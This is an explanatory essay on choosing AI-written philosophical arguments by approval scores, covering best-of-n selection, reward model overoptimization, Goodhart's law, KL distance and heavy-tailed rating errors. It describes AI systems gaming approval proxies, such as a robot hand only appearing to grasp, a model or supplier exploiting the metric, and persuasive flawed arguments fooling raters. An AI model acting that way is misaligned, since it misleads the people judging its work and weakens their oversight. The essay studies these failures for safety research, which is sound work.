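# Choosing AI-written philosophical arguments by approval: best-of-n selection, Goodhart's law and caps on selection

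## Choosing among AI-written arguments by their approval scores

Best-of-n selection gets better text out of a language model without changing the model. The model writes n drafts in response to one request, raters or a second model score every draft, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Engineers also call the method rejection sampling or reranking. It works on anything that someone can score, such as a summary, a piece of code or a philosophical argument.

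Suppose a researcher has a model write 64 objections to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A panel of raters gives each objection an approval score from 0 to 100, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. The panel is trying to estimate each objection's true quality, meaning whether it finds a real fault in utilitarianism and whether its steps hold. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so approval serves as a proxy, a score that people optimize in place of the thing they want. The base distribution is the spread of objections the model writes before anyone selects among them. Most are middling, some are confused and a few are sharp. Raising n, the number of objections written, doesn't change the base distribution, but the selected objection tends to have a higher approval score.

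Choosing from 64 answers is realistic. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time, which is a large gain without retraining. It is a gain in approval, since the evaluators expressed only a preference.

### Questions without an answer key

The researcher can't check the winning objection to utilitarianism against a known answer, as would be possible with a sum in arithmetic. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual, roughly, if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Its main examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. The Riemann conjecture is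 not conceptual in this sense, nor is the question of whether a given compound causes cancer. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, whether a set of axioms for voting systems is consistent is a mathematical question, but whether the axioms capture what people mean by a fair vote is a conceptual one.

An approval score is little more than an opinion poll unless people can weigh arguments whose conclusions they cannot settle. Cooper and colleagues defend the claim that people can do this with an imagined exchange. Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob might answer with trolley problems, in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than an action's consequences, or object that the theory runs into trouble when utilities are infinite. A reader with no settled view of utilitarianism can still compare these replies. The trolley objection is more central but will always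 rely on intuition. The infinity objection is easier to make watertight, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has restricted her theory to finite cases.

The example is convincing, but the general evidence is weaker. Cooper and colleagues concede that a theoretical justification is hard to give. They instead cite textbooks, which mostly teach arguments, and unsettled debates in which both sides acknowledge the same arguments as important. But agreement among philosophers is itself a form of approval, and either the arguments' true quality or the philosophers' shared training would explain it.

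In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith says he thinks philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other research that experiments and formal methods cannot easily check. He also finds it plausible that part of philosophy, especially ethics, depends on contingent human ways of extending concepts to new cases, with no objectively correct way to extend them. If so, the true quality of an argument might depend on what people would endorse after long reflection. That differs from the score a rater gives after ten minutes, so there is a gap between approval and true quality whether or not an objectively correct way exists.

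### Two links in the chain

Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique of a short text, so a single rater would need between five and sixteen hours for 64 objections and at least two working weeks for a thousand. Developers therefore train a second model on a sample of human ratings and use it to score the rest. This model is called an approval predictor or, in the technical literature, a reward model. Its score stands in for the raters' approval, which itself stands in for true quality.

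The link from predictor to approval fails, for example, when the predictor has learned that good objections tend to be long and gives its top score to a rambling draft that the panel would have marked down. The link from approval to true quality fails when the panel reads the winning draft carefully and approves of a persuasive flawed argument, one with a high approval score and low true quality. The same kind of failure occurred in a well-known robotics case, where a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

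These failures need different remedies. If the predictor predicts the panel's ratings poorly, more ratings and a larger predictor help, and a spot check by the panel will often expose the error. These measures don't help when the panel itself is wrong. A predictor that matched the panel perfectly would select the drafts that fool the panel, and the same people would tend to repeat their mistake on a second reading.

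Most experiments on the subject test only the link from predictor to approval. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard one, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller models to predict its scores, and then selected more and more strongly for high scores from the smaller models. The large model's score is called the gold score. It rose at first and later fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. The gold score stands in for true quality within the experiment, but in the chain above it corresponds to the panel's approval. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend is a separate source of overoptimization, which their set-up does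 not capture.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. People now more often quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

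*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In its basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal G it cares about, so it accepts every state whose metric M exceeds a threshold c. In our running example, the regulator is the researcher, the states are drafts, M is approval and G is true quality. Increasing n works like raising c.

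Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the metric equals the goal plus a random error, because selecting for a high metric also selects for the error. For example, a panel may score one of two equally good objections higher because it read that one when fresh and the other late in the afternoon. The winner out of 64 drafts probably had some merit and some luck, so its true quality will on average be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental kind of Goodhart effect because it affects every inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as apparently the easiest kind to correct, by using Bayes' rule to shrink high scores towards the average. In philosophy, the researcher would have to guess how much to shrink them, because there are no true scores to calibrate against. If the noise is the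 same for every draft, the correction changes how far to trust the winner but not which draft wins.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the metric tracked the goal. Among ordinary objections, those that anticipate more replies tend to be better, so raters reasonably reward them. But the top draft out of a hundred thousand may anticipate forty replies in one sentence each and answer none of them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this failure can happen. The assumed relationship between metric and goal may have been too simple all along, which nobody noticed because it fitted the ordinary cases. Or the relationship may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind is stronger than it can tolerate. Similarly, when an argument has more steps than a rater can hold in mind, the rating may plausibly start to depend on how assured the prose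 sounds. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

As Manheim and Garrabrant define it, causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Objections that cite the literature tend to be good ones, because well-read authors both cite more and argue better. A researcher who notices this and tells the model to add citations will get citations and perhaps higher approval, but not better arguments. Selection alone does not count as intervention, so causal Goodhart enters best-of-n selection only when people start to edit prompts or retrain the model in response to which arguments won. Misreading the causes while only selecting produces regressional or extremal effects instead. Gao and colleagues use "causal Goodhart" more loosely, for a predictor that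 rewards length when length and quality share a common cause.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. For example, a company that supplies the drafting model might want the public to believe that its chatbots have no moral status. It would only need the drafts with the highest approval to lean towards that conclusion, because nobody will read the others. The average draft could be unbiased. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* includes a model of this kind, in which the agent's goal and the metric it selects on are uncorrelated over the full set of states but correlated in the part that the regulator selects. The agent could also be the AI system itself. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

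*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes this division, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that regressional Goodhart does not feel like something the original law was about. For choosing arguments, though, it is useful to separate the regressional kind, because it is much milder than the others. If it were the only kind at work, and the noise were well behaved, true quality would keep rising with approval and the researcher would only overestimate the winner's quality. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the gold score fall, and they attributed this mainly to the extremal kind.

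### How much search can human judgment withstand?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that selection on approval must eventually fail for human raters, however good the predictor. He was commenting on Ngo (2021), *Why I'm excited about Debate*, which defended debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue with each other before a human judge. Yudkowsky described a simpler device, which he called the High-Rated Sentence Producer. An AI system writes English sentences, a human operator rates each from 1 to 100, and the system looks for sentences that will rate highly. He argued that selection would eventually fail even if the system had no hidden goals, made no long-term plans and could not seize the rating button.

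1. Human ratings are an imperfect proxy for validity, accuracy and the other things people want from an argument.
2. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved in balance with the persuaders of the ancestral environment, who were other humans. It is therefore "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search".
3. The harder a system searches for high ratings, the wider the range of possible sentences it covers, and the more likely it is to find places where the ratings err far upwards.
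4. The producer is worth having only if people rate its sentences above those a human would write in its place, and this implies that it searches harder against the ratings than a human does.
5. So if it searches hard enough, it will break the judgment of the person who rates it.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the third, and Yudkowsky specifies when it holds. Suppose that true value and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. An item that scores 3 then has, on average, 1.5 of value and 1.5 of error. If the variance of the error is ten times that of the value, an item that scores 11 has, on average, 1 of value and 10 of error. Its score is mostly error, but it is still better than the average item, whose value is 0. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, would not on its own make the producer's selection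 fail. The damage comes from regions where the proxy is much more prone to error than elsewhere, because selecting for high scores favours items from those regions.

His example is an early search engine that ranks pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". Among the pages already on the web, those that ranked highly often had recipes. But the highest-scoring pages anyone could write would just repeat the word, and spammers wrote such pages once they could gain from a high rank.

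The illustration also shows a limit of the argument. A spammer invents pages to suit the ranking, whereas picking the best of sixty-four drafts is closer to choosing among existing pages, because the model would have written those drafts anyway. This difference is less reassuring if developers have already trained the drafting model on human approval, as they commonly do, because that training has already done some of the search for what people approve of before the researcher samples any drafts.

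The second premise is an evolutionary conjecture, and Yudkowsky calls his own telling of it oversimplified. In Ngo's related but more hopeful account, arguers tried to convince listeners, and listeners tried to sort the more correct arguments from the less correct, so human reasoning has some built-in resistance. Neither writer estimates how strong that resistance is. On the fourth premise, AI systems that beat human persuaders were hypothetical in 2021 but now exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports on four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded more reliably than expert humans on policy issues and donations to charity. The result supports the premise about search, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgment failed, since a more persuasive system may also be right.

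Even if every premise is true, it follows only that a limit exists, and it might be 50 drafts or 50 billion. Carlsmith similarly says that the concepts guiding an AI system's behaviour need to withstand only as much optimization as the system will actually apply to them. The same standard seems right for a panel of raters.

The people replying in the thread mostly accepted the argument and looked for ways to move the limit. Ngo agreed with the case against the producer and said it was one reason he was interested in debate, which he hoped would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to eventually fail too, but hoped it would first help find a more scalable way to keep AI systems aligned with human aims. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

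Another commenter, William_S, proposed splitting arguments into steps. He would not expect this kind of failure if the producer could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and the operator judged each step without seeing the earlier ones, because proofs of harder theorems need more steps but not more complex ones. He thought it was hard to know whether debaters could split other arguments in the same way. The proposal looks hard to apply to philosophy. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to evaluate in the context of existing claims and theories, and the proposal removes much of that context. An operator who judges each step alone can also miss some classic faults, such as using "ought" to mean one thing in the second premise and another in the conclusion.

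A third commenter, Ofer, considered the reply that so much optimization is unnecessary because many copies of a roughly human-level system would be enough. He answered that training a network to be human-level and aligned may be harder than training it to get maximal ratings, because the target is narrower. This is a fair worry about training, but it applies less to best-of-n selection, where the researcher sets n by hand and can stop at 64.

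The other obvious remedy is to hire better judges. A developer who wants a model to improve at philosophy could have it write arguments and ask professional philosophers to grade them. Philosophers would catch many faults that a lay panel misses, but their grades are still approval scores, and a model trained on them learns what sounds right to philosophers. Even a well-meaning system could do harm by arriving at a mistaken ethical theory and arguing for it so well that its judges adopt it. The developer could try to prevent this by penalizing the model whenever it wins approval for a provably wrong claim. But few errors in moral philosophy can be proved, and it is unclear whether a habit learned on provable cases would carry over to the rest.

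The difficulty also affects readers of the winning argument. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that widespread AI-generated arguments that are highly persuasive but not reliably true would undermine people's warrant for beliefs they form through argument. This is called undercutting defeat, in which someone gains a reason to distrust the grounds for a belief but no reason to think the belief false. Someone who finds the winning objection to utilitarianism compelling, and then learns that it was chosen over 63 others for its approval score, is in a mild version of this position. The objection may be sound, but the fact that it convinces them is weaker evidence of soundness than it would have been if the researcher had drawn the objection at random.

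## How approval and KL distance grow with the number of drafts

Picking one objection to utilitarianism out of 64 changes the mix of objections that a researcher ends up with. KL distance, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the size of that change. It compares the base distribution Q, which gives the chance that the model writes a particular draft y, with the distribution P of drafts that come out of the selection. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the factor by which selection has made draft y likelier. KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio over the drafts that come out:

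KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If the researcher discards the lowest-scoring nine tenths of all drafts and picks at random from the rest, every surviving draft is ten times as likely as before, and the distance is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Without selection, every ratio is 1 and the distance is 0. The word "distance" is used loosely here, because swapping P and Q gives a different number. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL distance to measure how much optimization someone has done.

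### Deriving the best-of-n value

The calculation is short if it uses ranks instead of scores. This simplification loses little because best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same simplification.

1. Give each possible draft a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that scores below it. If no two drafts tie, an unselected draft is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1 everywhere.
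2. The best of n drafts has a rank below u only if all n drafts do. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is uⁿ.
3. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of that probability, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the base density is 1, this is also the ratio inside the logarithm. At the very top it equals n, so selection never makes any draft more than n times as likely as it was.
4. The KL distance is therefore the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1. Splitting the logarithm gives log n plus (n−1) times the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u.
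5. Integration by parts shows that this last integral equals −1/n.

The result is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For 64 drafts this is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats. The log n term would be the whole KL distance if best-of-n drew from the top 1/n of the distribution. The true value is almost a nat lower for large n because the winner often falls outside the top 1/n. The best of 64 drafts is in the top 1/64 only about 64% of the time.

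### When the formula is only an upper bound

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound when the model can write a finite number of distinct drafts. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs. In the running example, this would mean that the model could write only the trolley objection or the infinity objection, and the panel would always prefer the first. After 64 draws the researcher almost certainly has the trolley objection, which is about twice as likely as it was with a single draw. The distance is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its maximum, whereas the formula gives 3.17 and keeps growing with n.

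This correction hardly matters for long arguments, though it does for short answers, where the model can produce the same draft more than once. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single draft has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the distance by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 64 drafts and δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats, and any particular page of philosophy is usually far less likely than one in a million.

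Their proof assumes that no two drafts share a score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to tied scores and to infinitely many possible outputs, and shows that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and each belongs to only one draft. The bound still holds when scores tie because a coarser score distinguishes between fewer drafts, so selecting by it can't move the output further from the base distribution than selecting by a finer score would.

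### The square-root law for approval

How much approval the researcher gains at this KL distance depends on how the scores are distributed, and the usual starting point is the normal distribution. The best of n drafts scores roughly at the level that one draft in n exceeds. The upper tail of a normal distribution shrinks approximately as e^(−x²/2), where x is the height above the mean in standard deviations. Setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 log n). This estimate grows with n in the right way but is too high at ordinary values of n. For 64 drafts it gives 2.88, while the exact expected value is 2.34.

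The table gives the exact expected gain for normally distributed scores. Its last column assumes that each rating takes 5 to 15 minutes, as it did for Cooper and colleagues.

| Drafts (n) | KL distance (nats) | Approval gain (standard deviations) | Gain divided by √KL | Reading time for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 20–60 minutes |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.30 | 1.3–4 hours |
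| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.32 | 5–16 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.33 | 83–250 hours |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 1.35 | 5,000–15,000 hours |

The first four drafts raise approval by a full standard deviation. Going from 1,000 drafts to 60,000 adds about the same amount again.

The fourth column barely changes, so approval grows almost in proportion to the square root of KL distance. A hypothetical method that shifts the whole normal distribution of scores up by d standard deviations shows why. The logarithm of the density ratio at score x is then dx − d²/2, and its average over the shifted distribution, whose mean is d, is d²/2. The KL distance is therefore d²/2 nats, so the gain d equals √(2 KL), or 1.41 times √KL. At the values of n in the table, best-of-n achieves between 91% and 95% of that gain for the same KL distance.

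No way of selecting drafts or training the model can beat the shift. Mroueh proves that the expected gain is at most σ√(2 KL) if the tails of the base scores are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a different base distribution can raise this limit. If scores instead had an exponential upper tail, so that outstanding drafts were less rare, the gain would grow in proportion to the KL distance rather than its square root, and the best of 64 would score 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

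Evidence from trained predictors fits the law only loosely. Gao and colleagues found that their predictors' scores eventually grew roughly in line with √KL for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and they did not explain the discrepancy.

### What changes with real ratings

A panel's ratings have a maximum. If the average objection scores 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the table predicts 95 for the best of 64 and an impossible 109 for the best of 1,000, so the gain must flatten before 1,000 drafts. Mroueh's bound does not help much here, because without further knowledge of the spread it guarantees only that the best of 64 gains less than 126 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

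Ties appear when many drafts score near the maximum. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, two of three raters gave a critique an overall score of 1.00 out of 1.00, and the third gave it 0.95. If 5% of the objections to utilitarianism earned full marks and the researcher broke ties at random, the best of 1,000 would be a random draw from that 5%. The KL distance would level off at log 20, or 3.0 nats, although the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 drafts, and further drafts would take time to read without making the selection any stronger.

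The gain also depends on how the panel uses its scale. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change which draft is chosen. A panel that spread its marks more widely in this way would report a larger gain in points but select the same objection.

The regressional effect described earlier also makes part of the gain illusory. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that half of their variance comes from accidents that fresh raters wouldn't reproduce. The best of 64 drafts then scores 23 points above average on the first reading, but should score only about 12 points above average when fresh raters read it. Drawing more drafts does not reduce the share of the gain that disappears. Under the same assumptions, having 32 drafts read twice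 takes the same time and yields a lasting gain of 12.0 points instead of 11.7, so the researcher loses nothing by halving n and checking each score.

Ratings of philosophical arguments can be noisy. Cooper and colleagues had four raters score one critique of a proposal to require ethnically mixed neighbourhoods, and the overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70. They included this case to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical. Their test on 52 critiques is a better guide. It compared ratings with the group's average after discussion, using an error measure that runs from 0 to 1. The main rater's first ratings were off by 0.123 on average, and after she rechecked most of them, the error fell to 0.077. The raters also reported that a critique's strength was harder to score between about 0.2 and 0.8 than near the ends, and that differences of less than 0.3 in this range sometimes had no concrete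 reason. Choosing among middling drafts after one quick reading of each will therefore depend a good deal on luck.

WebGPT, the question-answering model described earlier, gives an idea of how much of the gain on the selecting score can be lost when new people judge the answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n drafts beats one fresh draft on that score at most n/(n+1) of the time, because the fresh draft has at least an equal chance of scoring highest among all n+1. For n = 64 the limit is 98.5%, but WebGPT's selected answers won 68% of the time with its evaluators. Some of the shortfall must come from errors in the predictor that chose the answers and some from noise and differences of taste among the evaluators, but the two percentages alone don't show how much comes from each.

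### From raters to predictors

A single rater working 2,000 hours a year would need between two and a half and seven and a half years to rate 60,000 drafts, and a panel of five would need five times as many hours in total. The whole dataset of Cooper and colleagues contains 1,458 ratings. They too used models to search more widely. For some entries, they generated many critiques, had their best model judges score them all, and then picked by hand from those the judges disagreed on or rated highly. Some of the highly rated critiques deserved their scores and some did not.

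An approval predictor saves time, but it also allows stronger selection than the panel's scores do. Mroueh notes that most predictors can output any number, so ties become rare and the KL formula is nearly exact again. In the example where 5% of objections get full marks from the panel, selecting by the panel's scores can move at most 3.0 nats. A predictor would also rank the drafts within that 5%, which the panel scored equally. The best of 1,000 would then move the full 5.91 nats, with the extra selection based only on the predictor's score.

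### Equal distance, unequal pressure

KL distance can be used to compare how strongly best-of-16 and best-of-64 optimize for approval on the same model, but not to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Over many rounds, the model writes drafts, a predictor scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring drafts more likely.

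Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same increase in score. Best-of-n searches close to the base distribution, and its distance grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's model, and without a penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that movement can be irrelevant to approval. If training leads a model to open every objection with a phrase it previously used once in a thousand drafts, that habit alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL distance. This is more than choosing the best of 1,000 drafts adds, and the panel might not care about the phrase.

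OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically go about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 drafts to cover the same distance. Covering the same distance does not imply selecting equally hard for approval, since, as OpenAI warns in the same article, "not all nats are equal". Best-of-n cannot go much further in practice, because 20 nats would take more than a billion drafts.

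The inefficiency comes from the training process, not from its goal. Khalaf and colleagues cite proofs that best-of-n comes close to the best possible win rate for its KL distance, and that for large n it can match the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With normal scores, that ideal solution is the upward shift described above, which would gain 2.34 standard deviations at a KL distance of 2.75 nats. The best of 64 needs 3.17 nats for the same gain. Real training runs end up much further from the base distribution than the ideal requires. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest the predictor's score as another possible measure, and the two methods looked more alike when compared that way.

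KL distance can also be misleadingly low, because it is an average. If a model returns a particular objection one time in a thousand, and the base model would have written it once in a billion drafts, that objection has become a million times as likely, yet the KL distance is only about 0.013 nats. Best-of-64 has a much larger KL distance but cannot make any draft more than 64 times as likely. Sriraman and Block therefore measure closeness to the base distribution with a quantity that depends on how much of the output consists of drafts whose probability has risen by more than a chosen factor.

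## What theory says about the true quality of the chosen argument

A researcher can calculate KL distance and estimate the approval gain without knowing whether any of the objections to utilitarianism is sound. The true quality of the winner depends on something that neither number measures, namely which drafts the panel misjudges. To see why, write each draft's approval score U as the sum of its true quality V and an error X:

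U = V + X

The error includes everything in the score that isn't quality, such as the effects of a rater's tiredness or preference for confident prose. Two panels can be equally accurate on average and still pick very different winners, because best-of-n selection depends only on the top scores, where errors may differ from those elsewhere.

### Independent normal noise

In the mildest case, quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. A draft that scores u above average then has an expected quality of h²u above average, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

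h² = Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

In the equal-variance case, h² is one half. If both variances are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the best of 64 drafts scores 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.31 above average and has an expected quality of 1.66. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58 above average and has an expected quality of 2.29, so quality keeps rising with n. A panel that made no errors would pick an objection with an expected quality of 2.34 from the same 64 drafts. The noisy panel would need about 1,300 drafts to do as well.

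Decision theorists call this regressional effect the optimizer's curse, and economists call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the idea to language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test.

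Animal breeders use an equation to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring, and the same equation applies to choosing among arguments. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected measured lead over the average draft is σκ and its expected true lead is h²σκ, so the measurement overstates the lead by (1 − h²)σκ on average.

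Hu and Tang also allow for an error that all drafts share. A panel that dislikes utilitarianism, for example, might overrate every objection to it by ten points. That bias doesn't affect which objection wins. So when the researcher compares drafts with each other, only errors that differ between drafts lower h².

The formula was fairly accurate where Hu and Tang could check it. They tested systems on questions with known answers, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used to choose the winner. When they used 16 questions to choose the winner, its true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Across nine settings and various test sizes, the formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064, though it overestimated the ratio where the true effects of the rewrites had heavy tails.

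Normal noise can still do harm if the researcher repeatedly revises one objection instead of choosing among fresh drafts. Suppose a rewrite is worse than the current version by e, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of e. Most such rewrites will lose. Those that win have an average error of 1.53e in their favour, so they look better by about half of e while being worse by e. Hu and Tang show that if every rewrite is equally harmful and each comparison uses fresh test questions, quality drifts downwards while every accepted change looks like an improvement. Best-of-n selection from a fixed base distribution avoids this problem, because under independent normal noise the winner is on average better than the pool it came from.

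### Errors with heavy tails

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, and the result changes if they are merely unusual. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose that quality is normal with variance 1, as before, but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve whose tail shrinks only as 1/x³. A draft's expected quality is then about 1.0 if it scores 3 above average, 0.4 if it scores 10 above, and 0.04 if it scores 100 above. A quality of 100 is practically impossible, so a score of 100 must come from a huge error and is almost no evidence of the draft's quality.

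Kwa and colleagues prove this in general for someone who picks at random from all drafts that score above a threshold t. Their theorem covers best-of-n selection as well. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the drafts that the model could write with a higher score, so the runner-up sets the threshold, and that threshold rises with n. As t grows, the expected quality of the chosen draft returns to the base average if four conditions hold:

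- Quality and error are independent.
- Quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of quality is much lighter than the tail of the error. For some power p above 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

A companion theorem gives the opposite result when the error X has a light tail. If quality and error are independent, quality has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, expected quality grows without limit as selection gets stronger. Normally distributed error meets the tail condition. Neither theorem covers error with an exponential tail. In that case, if quality is normal, the winner's expected quality levels off above the base average.

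For reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL distance, Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance if the reward has a heavy tail. The model only has to produce drafts that score above some very large t with a probability of about c/t. This raises the average reward by roughly c, while the KL distance shrinks to zero as t grows. Quality stays near the base level if it has a light tail. But the theorem shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL distance.

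Heavy-tailed errors make selection ineffective, but they don't make it harmful. If the error is independent of quality, a better draft is at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given threshold, whatever the shape of the error. The drafts that score above it are therefore at least as good on average as the base distribution. The winner can be worse on average than a random draft only if the panel's errors depend on quality.

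A rating scale from 0 to 100 has no tails. Bounding the reward this way prevents the problem in training with a KL penalty, where the size of the score matters, but not in best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. If raters' impressions are heavy-tailed and the raters then compress them onto a 100-point scale, the same draft still wins, apart from ties.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open-source approval predictors. The larger predictor, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. The smaller gave roughly normal scores to 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A separate search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. The highest-scoring string was so improbable that producing it 1%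 of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

For someone choosing among 64 or 1,000 drafts, the ordinary responses provide the best of this evidence, because best-of-n selection never reaches much further into the tail than a sample of 16,000 responses does. The evidence is still indirect, because Kwa and colleagues inferred from the scores they observed that the errors were also light-tailed, and neither predictor was trained on ratings of philosophical arguments.

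Quality should keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of it, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Even a mild dependence of rating error on quality can stop the gains. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, raters judge quality perfectly except when it lies between −1 and 1, where their scores have a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. Among drafts that score above 4, those from this middle range outnumber those with quality above 4 by more than 500 to 1. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality returns to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because better drafts within the middle range need a smaller error to pass the threshold, but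 either way expected quality stops growing. Philosophical ratings may follow a similar pattern, since Cooper and colleagues' raters found strength hardest to score in the middle of the scale.

### Errors concentrated in persuasive flawed arguments

Now suppose 1% of the objections the model writes are persuasive but flawed. Each has a quality of −2, worse than about 98% of sound drafts, but gets higher approval than any sound draft. The other 99% are sound, and their approval equals their quality plus independent noise. Quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An unselected draft has an expected quality of 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02.

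1. The chance that a batch of n drafts contains no flawed argument is 0.99ⁿ.
2. In that case the winner is the best-scoring of n sound drafts. Its score is √2 × κ above average and half of that is quality, so its expected quality is κ/√2.
3. If the batch contains even one flawed argument, a flawed argument wins, and the quality is −2.

The expected quality of the winner is therefore

0.99ⁿ × κ/√2 − 2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

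With 11 drafts, κ is 1.59, and the result is 0.895 × 1.12 − 2 × 0.105 = 0.795. With 60 drafts, κ is 2.32, and the result is 0.547 × 1.64 − 2 × 0.453 = −0.01.

| Drafts (n) | Chance of no flawed draft | Expected quality if none is flawed | Expected quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 90% | 1.12 | 0.795 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 72% | 1.46 | 0.51 |
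| 60 | 55% | 1.64 | −0.01 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.66 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.29 | −2.00 |

Quality peaks at n = 11 and falls back to the base level just after n = 60. At the peak, one more draft would improve the best sound objection by about 0.03. It would also have a 1% chance of replacing that objection with a flawed one, a loss of about 3.1, so the expected loss is also about 0.03. Beyond 11 drafts, each further draft adds less improvement, while the risk does not shrink. A researcher who drew 64 objections would do slightly worse on average than one who drew only one, although the approval score would look excellent.

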